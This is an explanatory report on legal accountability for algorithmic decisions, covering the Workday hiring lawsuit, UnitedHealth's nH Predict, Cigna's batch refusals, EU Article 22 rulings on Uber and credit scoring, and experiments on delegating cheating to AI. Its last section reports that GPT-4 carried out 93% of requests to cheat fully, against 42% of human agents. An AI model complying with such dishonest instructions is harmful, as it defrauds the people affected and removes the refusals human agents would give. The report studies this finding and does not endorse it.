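The theory allows an injured applicant to sue both the company that designed the filter and the employer that used it. Otherwise, each could blame the other. The theory does not release employers from responsibility. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut now bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

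### From one applicant to 15,000

On 16 May 2025 the court preliminarily certified a nationwide collective for the age claim. In a collective action, people with similar claims can opt in to an existing case. Judge Lin accepted that the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants could be a single policy affecting all of them, even though they had different qualifications and applied to different employers. In her order, she described their common injury as being "denied the right to compete on equal footing with other candidates" (quoted in Law and the Workplace, 2025).

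The court did not find that the injury had happened. The law firm Akin notes in *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* that Workday could ask the court to reconsider after both sides had exchanged evidence. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights, Workday had warned the court that the collective might be enormous, saying that about 1.1 billion applications had been rejected through its system during the period. That figure counts rejections for any reason by employers using the platform, so it doesn't show how many the AI influenced.

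The US government changed its position while the case was under way. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, had backed Mobley against Workday's attempt to have the case dismissed. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The order did not repeal the laws, so applicants can still bring such claims, but they have to pay for the case and gather the evidence themselves.

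In January 2026, Workday argued that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts had taken that view, according to HR Dive, but the age claim continued. In June 2026, the judge also refused to dismiss claims of disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*).

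By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined the age collective. On 10 November, Workday asked the court to break it up and to reject separate proposed classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" in dispute. It argues that employers choose whether to turn on its AI features and how to configure them, and that their recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that the AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the great majority of those who joined. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027. If Workday wins on the age collective, its members would have to pursue their claims individually.

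Workday's point about recruiters is weaker if the software determines which applications they read. As the example of the filter shows, people can make every final decision and still have no influence over most of the outcome. But Workday's point about evidence is serious. Applicants cannot have lost a job because of AI that never processed their application, so the plaintiffs must connect the features to actual rejections.

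Workday also compares the plaintiffs' reports about 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features with their reports about nearly 500 that had not. Applicants described rejection or silence from both groups. The comparison is weak evidence about discrimination because the collective consists of people who didn't get the job. To test the claim, an expert would need to know how often older and younger applicants succeeded with the features on and off. Workday says that the data obtained for the case contain no ages and that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age. Nobody can calculate an adverse impact ratio without ages or a reliable way to estimate them.

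Whether applicants can combine their cases also affects whether anyone can detect a difference in pass rates. If a filter like the one in the example passed 40% of younger applicants and 24% of older ones, an employer with 20 applicants in each group would expect eight younger people and about five older ones to pass. Chance could easily explain a gap of three. The same gap in pass rates would be unmistakable across thousands of employers, but only the vendor, or a court that lets the applicants combine their cases, could see it.

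## Insurance claims refused with an algorithm and a human signature

Patients are suing UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, over nH Predict, software that forecasts how much care an elderly person will need after leaving hospital. They say the software cuts off their coverage. UnitedHealth says its own doctors make every refusal, much as Workday says its customers' recruiters decided whom to reject.

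The patients have Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth reviews their stays in skilled nursing facilities, where people recover from serious illnesses or injuries such as strokes and broken bones.

### What the software predicts and who signs

According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. It estimates the length of the stay, the therapy needed, how much function the patient will regain, the risk of a return to hospital and the help needed at home, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The company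 says facilities, families and its own care coordinators all receive this information. The plaintiffs say that patients and their doctors rarely see it, and that staff respond to requests for it by saying it is proprietary.

About 1,500 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, review ongoing stays. They use the forecast to help set the date of each review. On that date, the coordinator collects the patient's records and either approves more days or refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. Coordinators cannot refuse care. The medical director applies Medicare's criteria and, according to the company, does not rely on nH Predict.

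This arrangement should protect patients, because either person can approve the care. If each person wrongly refused 20% of qualified patients and their errors were independent, only 4% would wrongly lose coverage at any one review. But a patient in a nursing facility faces a series of reviews, and at 4% each, five reviews would wrongly end coverage for about 18% of qualified patients. Because the forecast helps set the review schedule, it affects how many patients wrongly lose coverage even if the medical director never looks at it.

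Predicting how long a patient will stay is also different from judging how long she needs to stay. If nH Predict gave the median stay of similar patients, half of them would stay longer than predicted even if the median were exactly right. And if coverage tends to end near the predicted date, patients who cannot pay for more care will leave then, which makes the forecast look accurate.

### What staff were allegedly told

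The original *Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company set targets to keep stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the projections. These claims come from the news site STAT. Brown (2023) reports that STAT had reviewed internal documents on the matter. UnitedHealth Group denies both claims in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), but doesn't give its own account of any targets.

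On a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. The target would be only slightly looser if it applied to a coordinator's average. Fifty patients with predicted stays of 20 days would have ten spare days between them. If one patient needed all ten, the coordinator could approve extra days for anyone else only if some patients left early.

### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. That July, UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his nursing facility, saying he could safely leave. He lost several appeals, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later (Payerchin, 2023, *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*). His estate and that of another patient sued in November 2023, and more patients joined later. They want to represent everyone whose benefits the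 company refused because of the nH Predict algorithm, but the court has not yet decided whether they can.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws behind them. His *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025) let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. UnitedHealth's insurance documents promise that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about care, so the court can examine whether the company kept that promise and doesn't have to decide what care Medicare should cover.

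The case is therefore about who made the decisions, not whether they were medically right. UnitedHealth could lose even if every refusal was correct, or win even if its physicians made many mistakes. For the same reason, *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) proposes, as one measure of damages, the extra premiums that members paid for a review they allegedly never got.

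| Question | Plaintiffs' allegation | UnitedHealth's reply | What is established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who refuses care? | nH Predict, in place of doctors | Medical directors, without relying on nH Predict | The court has left this open |
| Did staff have to follow the forecast? | Yes, to within 1% | Denies it | No court finding |
| Did refusals increase? | Yes, because of nH Predict | Denies it | A Senate report found a large increase, but the cause is disputed |
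| How many refusals were wrong? | 90% | Denies it | Unknown |

A 2024 Senate investigation found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But the company says naviHealth took over these reviews and began using nH Predict for its patients at the same time, in July 2019. Comparing the years before and after therefore cannot separate the effect of the software from that of new reviewers and procedures. The pandemic also began months later.

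The plaintiffs may soon have better evidence. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered the company to hand over documents about why it developed nH Predict and whether it meant the software to replace physicians' judgment. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) also covers how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors, what savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and what its internal AI Review Board did. The company does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data, which limits what outsiders can learn about the forecasts. But records of pay and discipline are more useful for finding out whether staff were free to ignore the forecasts.

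On 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth add another defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from suing over prices filed with a regulator. The court also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts and asked both sides to propose new dates for later stages (*Minute Entry*, 2026). Under the May timetable, the plaintiffs had until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and the case was to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because a further scheduling order followed on 18 September, according to Georgetown Law.

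### Why 90% of appeals is not 90% of refusals

The 90% figure is the complaint's estimate of the share of appealed refusals that are reversed, which it calls the AI's error rate. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of members appeal, but that figure comes from a study of a different market, the plans that people buy under the Affordable Care Act. Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, gives figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). In 2023, insurers refused 3.2 million requests for approval. Patients appealed about 12% of those refusals and won more than 80% of the appeals.

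Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, patients appeal 100, and 80 of the appeals succeed. If every appeal was decided correctly, 80 of those refusals were wrong and 20 were correct. Nothing is known about the other 900, so the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 8%, if those 900 were all correct, to 98%, if they were all wrong.

More generally, if patients appeal a share *a* of refusals and win a share *r* of those appeals, the share wrongly refused lies between

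*ar* and 1 − *a*(1 − *r*).

The complaint's figures of 0.2% and 90% give a range of 0.18% to 99.98%. The range for Medicare Advantage as a whole is about 10% to 98%.

The reversal rate could overstate or understate the true error rate. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would raise the reversal rate. But the sickest patients may be too ill to appeal even when their cases are strong, which would lower it. Appeals can also succeed because the doctor sends records that the insurer never had, so the original refusal may have been reasonable at the time. And Lokken's lost appeals would count as correct refusals, although his family still disputes them.

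Reviewing a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed would narrow the range. Independent physicians could judge each case by Medicare's criteria, without seeing the forecast or the original decision. Suppose an insurer had 100,000 refusals in the same proportions as above, and the physicians found that 120 of 400 sampled refusals (30%) were wrong. The overall estimate would be 35% (8% from the appeals and 27% from the rest), with a margin of about four percentage points. Two physicians should read each file, since doctors often disagree about how much care someone needs.

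This would measure the errors of the whole process, both human and algorithmic. To find out what nH Predict contributes, the company could hide the forecast from a random half of its coordinators for a few months. If the patients of those coordinators received more days of care and at least as many of them returned to hospital, the extra days might have been unnecessary. If fewer returned, the forecast was probably cutting useful care short.

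### Cigna's signatures in batches

Physicians at the insurer Cigna signed refusals so quickly that individual review is very unlikely. Its PxDx system checks the diagnosis on a claim against a list of those for which Cigna will cover the test or procedure. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a doctor to sign the refusal. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours. Cigna is fighting a lawsuit that, as Potter notes, alleges a similar rate of about one refusal a second.

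Cigna replied that reporters had misrepresented PxDx. It said the system is simple code-matching, not AI, and speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap procedures. It also said the check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. This is an important difference from nH Predict, since a patient whose nursing coverage ends has to pay or leave. But a patient whose claim Cigna refuses may still get an unexpected bill.

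Whether PxDx counts as AI makes little difference to the doctor's role, because a list of codes can decide a claim as completely as a neural network can. If the list is right for nearly every claim, a company could defend using it without a doctor, provided that patients know their claim was refused under a rule and can easily ask for a person to review it. A signature given in 1.2 seconds adds no medical judgment, and it may lead patients to believe that a doctor has considered their case.

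### How a doctor can sign without deciding

The two companies describe very different reviews, but in both the doctor has formal authority. Her real authority depends on whether she has time to read the file, whether the file contains what she needs, and whether she can disagree without being penalized.

Suppose software recommends 1,000 refusals and 200 of them are wrong. The doctor has time to study a quarter of the files. The fact that shows the mistake is in the file 80% of the time. When she finds it, she overrides the recommendation only half the time, because she has a target to meet or would have to justify herself. She therefore corrects 20 of the 200 errors:

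200 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20.

She would correct 80 if she had time to read everything, and 160 if she could also disagree freely. To correct the last 40, she would need information from outside the file. For instance, a therapist may know that the patient's only bathroom is up a flight of stairs, but a medical director will learn this only if someone writes it down or she calls the facility.

Targets make some mistakes more visible than others. If the alleged 1% target existed, a long stay would have counted against whoever approved it, while a wrongful refusal would have been discovered only if the patient appealed. The loan officers in Zhejiang had a similar reason to refuse borderline cases. The physician who signs is also the most obvious person to blame if a refusal turns out badly, even if someone else set her workload.

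An insurer can test whether its doctors really review the cases referred to them. Two signs are the time they spend on each file and the share of referred cases they approve, though a low share could just mean that coordinators refer only clear cases. A better test is to add, unannounced, some files whose recommended refusal is known to be wrong. If doctors sign most of those refusals too, their review is nominal. European courts have had to decide a very similar question about automated dismissals and credit scores.

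### California's requirement that a physician decide

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), which took effect in January 2025, bars AI and other software from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional with the right expertise may do that, after considering the patient's history, circumstances and own doctor's recommendation. Insurers may still use software in their reviews, but the software can't rely solely on data about groups of patients, and regulators can inspect it.

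The duty to consider each patient's circumstances is the most valuable part of the act. California law already required a qualified professional to make these refusals, so a law that required only a signature would have changed little. But the act sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't mention productivity targets. UnitedHealth's use of medical directors would comply with the act if the company describes it accurately, which is the point in dispute in *Lokken*. To enforce the act well, a regulator would need records of how long reviews take and how often doctors disagree with the software. Comparing those records from before and after January 2025, along with refusal rates and the results of a sample like the one above, would show whether the act has changed insurers' decisions.

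The act would probably not have helped the patients in *Lokken*, although three of them lived in California. The Medicare Act overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans, and the court dismissed most of the patients' legal claims for the same reason. But federal rules for these plans are similar. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that a predicted length of stay could not by itself justify ending a patient's coverage.

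### What CVS told its investors

Investors have also sued CVS Health, which owns the insurer Aetna, in a proposed class action accusing it of concealing how much of its profit came from AI. A federal judge in New York dismissed part of the case but let the investors pursue claims over what the court called "actionable half-truths" about the effects of CVS's use of AI, according to Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions*. The ruling doesn't establish that CVS misled anyone.

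A half-truth is an accurate statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. US securities law generally allows a company to say nothing about a subject, but once it explains its profits, it can't leave out facts if doing so would make the explanation misleading. For example, if an insurer credited a good year to careful management when most of the gain came from software that a regulator might soon restrict, its shareholders would think the profits were safer than they were.

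Such lawsuits give companies a reason to tell investors how much they depend on AI, but they help patients less, because patients need to know why an insurer refused a particular claim. The investors in the CVS case could win without the court examining whether any patient should have received more care.

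## Dismissed drivers, credit scores and the European test of a real human decision

In the European Union, a refusal that someone signed in 1.2 seconds, the average time reported at Cigna, would probably count as a decision made by software. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts such decisions. Drivers who lost their accounts on ride-hailing apps and people who could not get credit have gone to court over this rule, and judges have had to decide how much a person must do before a decision counts as human.

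### When software may decide alone

Article 22 has applied since 2018 and now applies alongside the EU's AI Act. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), it covers a decision about an individual that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects or significantly affects the person. Refusing a loan or closing a driver's account has the required effect, while choosing which advert to show someone usually doesn't. The article is worded as a right, but Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads it as a prohibition in principle. A company can therefore break it even if nobody has objected.

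Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on SHUFA* lists three exceptions that allow software to decide alone: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

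Adding a person to the process doesn't automatically take it outside Article 22. Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time") that, under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and their involvement must be more than symbolic.

### From fraud alert to dismissal at Uber

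Uber uses software to detect possible fraud by drivers. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making* summarises Uber's account, in which a specialised team investigated each alert using internal protocols and its own experience. Two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that this was meaningful human involvement. In a related case, the court ordered Uber's rival Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first Dutch ruling to recognise a right to such an explanation.

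Four drivers appealed, three in the UK and one in Portugal. Uber had told each driver that it had closed their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Three of the messages gave no details of what the driver had done, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. The review team worked in Kraków, Poland, and nobody there had heard the drivers' side. Two employees who read the same file and never speak to the driver are likely to make the same mistakes, so requiring both to agree adds less protection than it seems to.

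On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's defence. It found that Uber had not shown the team's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court, a set of London barristers. TaxiPoint, a trade news site, reports that Uber had also failed to make the reviewers' qualifications clear. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court had no example of the team contacting a driver after a temporary block and using the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

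Uber could not show that its reviewers did more than approve the software's alerts. That was enough for the court, which did not need to establish that they approved every one. A company that wants its human review to count therefore has to keep evidence of the reviewers' work. It could record review times and approval rates, which would also be useful at an insurer, and how often a driver's explanation changes the result. Uber defined fraud, its software picked the suspects and its staff could formally overrule the software, but the drivers had no way to reach those staff. The drivers won information they could use to contest the accusation, but the ruling doesn't show that they were innocent.

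In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, €824,990,000, for cases that had no human reviewers. The fine followed complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator, says that Uber's software had suspended accounts over suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently closed them over low customer ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed. In ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company says that the regulator examined policies Uber dropped years ago, and that it now has human reviews and lets drivers appeal.

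The foundation WIE International has brought a Dutch class action arguing that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and decides who is offered each ride. These decisions happen too often for a person to review each one, so Uber's defence may depend on showing that automation is necessary for its contracts with drivers. The foundation argues that no exception to Article 22 applies.

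### What Uber and Ola had to disclose

The GDPR gives people who face solely automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In the appeal against Uber and two related cases, the Amsterdam court treated much of the companies' everyday management as automated decisions covered by this right, including assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and calculating "fraud probability scores", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*.

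Uber and Ola had to disclose the factors in a decision and their relative weights at an aggregate level, and explain the decision fully enough for the driver to understand the reasons. The companies objected that this would expose trade secrets. The court replied that they could protect their secrets by disclosing only part of the information, so withholding all of it was neither necessary nor proportionate.

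Uber was slow to comply. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ordered it to pay €584,000 because it still had not properly explained two of the dismissals, according to the drivers' union ADCU in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*. Each further day of delay would add €4,000. The court enforced the drivers' right to an explanation, but they had spent years without a full answer to an accusation they lost their income over.

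The Amsterdam court also limited the right to an explanation to decisions that software makes alone. As Metikoš points out, a person may make the final decision after an algorithm has done most of the analysis, and under this reading the driver has no right to an explanation of the algorithm. The Austrian data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020 and granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated. Under the narrow reading, if Uber gave its Kraków team real authority, drivers would get a better review but lose their right to know how the fraud score works, even though the score would still determine whom the team investigated.

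### SCHUFA and the score that decides

At Uber, the software and the reviewers belonged to one company. In lending, one firm often calculates a score and another refuses the loan, so each can hold the other responsible. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit reference agency, argued that it only supplied a probability of repayment and that the lender made the decision. Workday makes almost the same argument about its hiring software.

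In *OQ v Land Hessen*, a person who had been refused a loan wanted to know how the credit agency SCHUFA had arrived at their score. The CJEU ruled in December 2023 that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* observes that this was enough even if bank employees took part.

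The court was concerned about a gap in protection. The bank usually doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores, so it cannot explain them. If the bank alone were treated as making the decision, the agency would not have to explain them either. The ruling therefore extends responsibility to the agency, which has the information. It doesn't ban credit scoring, because an exception may still apply. The CJEU sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to consider whether German law provides one.

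It is hard to tell from refusal rates alone how strongly a bank draws on a score. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its officers may be following the score, or they may be studying each file and agreeing with the score because it is accurate. The bank could find out by hiding the score from some officers. If those officers still refused about 95 of every 100 such applicants, the score would be changing few decisions, but if they refused only 60, it would be determining many.

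The agency cannot run this test itself. Its legal duties depend partly on how its customers behave, so it has good reason to require banks to report how often they depart from its scores. A bank that can show real departures also helps its own case under Article 22.

### What Dun & Bradstreet Austria had to explain

The SCHUFA case settled who could be responsible for a credit score, but not how much that firm must explain. That question arose when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria was unfavourable (SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*). The contract would have brought in €240 over two years, so the operator had little reason to pay someone to review her case.

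In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. It doesn't have to hand over the algorithm, and a complicated formula would not be an adequate explanation. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

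For example, suppose the operator accepts scores of 500 or more and the customer scored 460. The agency could tell her that its records show her at her current address for only three months, and that a year there would have raised her score to 520. If she has lived there for six years, she can have the record corrected and apply again. If she did move three months ago, she learns why she was refused a phone contract but has no quick way to get one. She might still object that moving house is weak evidence of whether she pays her bills.

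Dun & Bradstreet relied on an Austrian law that generally denied people access to information if disclosure would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU ruled out such blanket exclusions, according to Lawyers Week's *CJEU C-203/22 Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A firm that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides what the customer may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes the proceedings as confidential.

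This arrangement also lets an authority that has seen the software's workings check whether a simple explanation matches what the software did, which a customer cannot do. The duty to explain falls on the scoring firm, so the phone operator cannot end the matter by telling the customer that a computer refused her. However, to get an explanation over a €10-a-month phone contract, she has to know that the scoring firm exists, ask it and perhaps sue.

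### A stronger rule for people who work through apps

The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831), which the EU adopted in October 2024, goes further than Article 22 for about 43 million people who work through apps. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss them (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). A platform cannot avoid this rule by citing a contract or the worker's consent.

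The directive also requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and to give those staff the training and authority to override automated decisions. Platforms may not punish them for doing so. A similar rule would forbid the discipline that patients allege at UnitedHealth. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, with the participation of workers' representatives.

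A platform that restricts, suspends or closes a worker's account must give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to answer in writing. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, compensate her. She can also demand an explanation even when software only supported a human decision, which closes the gap that Metikoš found in the Amsterdam rulings.

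The directive doesn't set a minimum time for a human decision, so an employee who clicked "suspend" after every alert might comply with the wording. The Amsterdam court's approach would help, because judges could ask the platform for evidence that its staff sometimes decide against suspension.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), citing the news site EUobserver, reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had partly met the requirements. Germany had not published a draft by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

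The delay matters because a directive generally gives workers no rights against a private company until their country passes a law to implement it. The GDPR is a regulation and applies directly. A driver dismissed in Berlin in December 2026 can use Article 22 of the GDPR, with its exceptions and its uncertain right to an explanation. A driver dismissed in Tallinn is covered by the directive's stronger rules.

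### Proposals to loosen Article 22, and the UK's new rule

In late 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into something more permissive. The proposal would also have let companies treat automation as necessary for a contract even when a person could have made the decision. The member states' first compromise draft dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. In April 2026 the Council of the EU was still negotiating a second draft of the package, and Article 22 had not changed.

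The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened it. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, writes that the law used to ban significant automated decisions, with exceptions, and now permits them with safeguards. Companies must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules remain stricter for sensitive data, such as health information.

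| | GDPR Article 22 | Platform Work Directive | UK rule since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May software close an account by itself? | Only under an exception | No | Usually, with safeguards |
| When must a person act? | Before the decision or, under most exceptions, afterwards on request | Before the decision, and again on request | Afterwards, on request |
| Does the rule require an explanation if software only supported a human decision? | Disputed | Yes | No |

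The timing of human review can matter a great deal. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 100,000 drivers commit fraud, and its software flags 90% of them and 2% of honest drivers, or 900 fraudsters and 1,980 honest people. If a person must decide before any suspension, staff have to review all 2,880 cases. If the software may suspend drivers first, and 40% of the honest ones and 20% of the fraudsters contest it, staff review only 972. But 1,188 honest drivers then lose their accounts without anyone reviewing their cases.

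At €10 each, reviewing the other 1,908 cases would cost €19,080, or about €16 for each of those honest drivers, much less than most of them would lose in a week without work. But 900 fraudsters would keep their accounts while they wait, so the platform needs to review cases quickly and start with those where fraud could do the most harm.

False alarms seem to be common. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared. This suggests that a right to a review helps many people, provided they use it and the reviewer takes it seriously, although, as with insurance appeals, the figure isn't an error rate. The UK's data protection regulator found evidence that organisations are inconsistent about meaningful human involvement (ICO's *ADM impact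 assessment* (2026)), so the safeguards may be weaker in practice than they look in the act.

### What an explanation is good for, and what it gives away

An explanation helps most when the company has its facts wrong. A driver accused of faking trips at an airport can show that she was on holiday, or that her phone had been stolen, but only if she knows which trips the company means. If she has rent to pay, a reply within the directive's two-week deadline may help her more than a complete account of the algorithm two years later.

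A person can do much less about a decision when the facts are right but the rule is bad. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. A rider who learned that absences had lowered her ranking would still have had to take the company to court to change the rule.

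Knowing the rules could also prevent harm. In the same article, Simet and Bacciarelli report that drivers in a dozen countries accepted rides they thought unsafe, because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. A platform could tell drivers if refusing a ride on safety grounds doesn't count against them, and regulators should know if it does.

Platforms argue that disclosure helps people who cheat. The Amsterdam court rejected this as a reason for withholding information about fraud allegations, according to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*. The argument is still partly valid, depending on what the company discloses. If Uber announced that it investigates anyone with more than 15 cancelled trips a week, dishonest drivers would stop at 15. If it instead told one driver that it suspected her because of 19 cancellations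 on particular dates, she could answer the charge, and Uber would reveal much less about the threshold.

It also depends on how easily people can change what the software measures. A borrower who learns that paying bills on time raises her score can use that knowledge only by paying on time, which is what the lender wants. If the score also depended on what kind of phone she used, she could borrow a better one to apply. A factor that stops predicting repayment once people know about it may be a poor reason for refusing someone credit.

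Drivers can learn more by combining the explanations they each receive. If a hundred drivers compare theirs and find that Uber never flagged anyone with 15 cancellations or fewer, they have discovered the threshold. The same comparison could reveal that the software flags immigrant drivers twice as often for the same behaviour. Worker Info Exchange, the non-profit data trust that brought the Amsterdam appeals for the drivers, helps workers obtain and pool their data. A platform worried about revealing the threshold could give the full data to a regulator in confidence, as the CJEU required for trade secrets, and publish the error rates for each group of drivers.

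## Experiments on cheating through AI, and who is responsible

Many people who would not lie themselves are willing to have an algorithm cheat for them. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments that tested this.

### How the instructions affected honesty

In the basic task, participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent per point. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who always reported a six earned 60. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had to leave the reporting to simple software. In the second, with 801 people, delegating was optional and about half of those offered the choice took it. The results were very similar:

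| How the participant reported | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Every report matched the roll | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number | All six rules were accurate | 75% |
| By choosing one of three sets of training examples | Choosing the accurate set | 50% |
| By setting a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | Choosing full accuracy | 15% |

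The last row partly reflects how the researchers counted. Only one of the dial's seven settings was honest, so random settings would have been honest 14% of the time. At least a quarter of people turned the dial all the way to profit, though, so their choices were not random. The main results also held when Köbis and colleagues instead compared the numbers reported.

The researchers attribute the pattern to deniability. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" can hardly avoid seeing that it is a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can earn the same money without spelling the lie out. Deniability doesn't explain everything, because honesty also fell by 20 points among people who had to write the rules, which the researchers had not expected.

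In a follow-up, *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat with the dial because they don't know exactly what it does. They gave the dial to 788 people and showed half of them what the software would report at each setting. That half tried out more settings but cheated just as much. When the researchers changed the labels to "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating", the share of people choosing full honesty rose from 11% to 30%, and the average gain from cheating fell from 16 pence to 11.

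So people could know what the software would do and still cheat, as long as the instruction sounded respectable. Some may have taken the label "maximize profit" as permission to cheat. A company that sets a profit target can give its staff the same impression.

### Requests that people refused and AI carried out

In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for AI. Another 975 people and GPT-4 then acted as the agents. The human agents could earn up to 50 cents for doing what the writer wanted, so refusing could cost them money.

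The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that people complied with 42% of the requests for full cheating, while GPT-4 complied with 93%. Replacing staff with AI could therefore increase cheating even if managers didn't ask for it more often.

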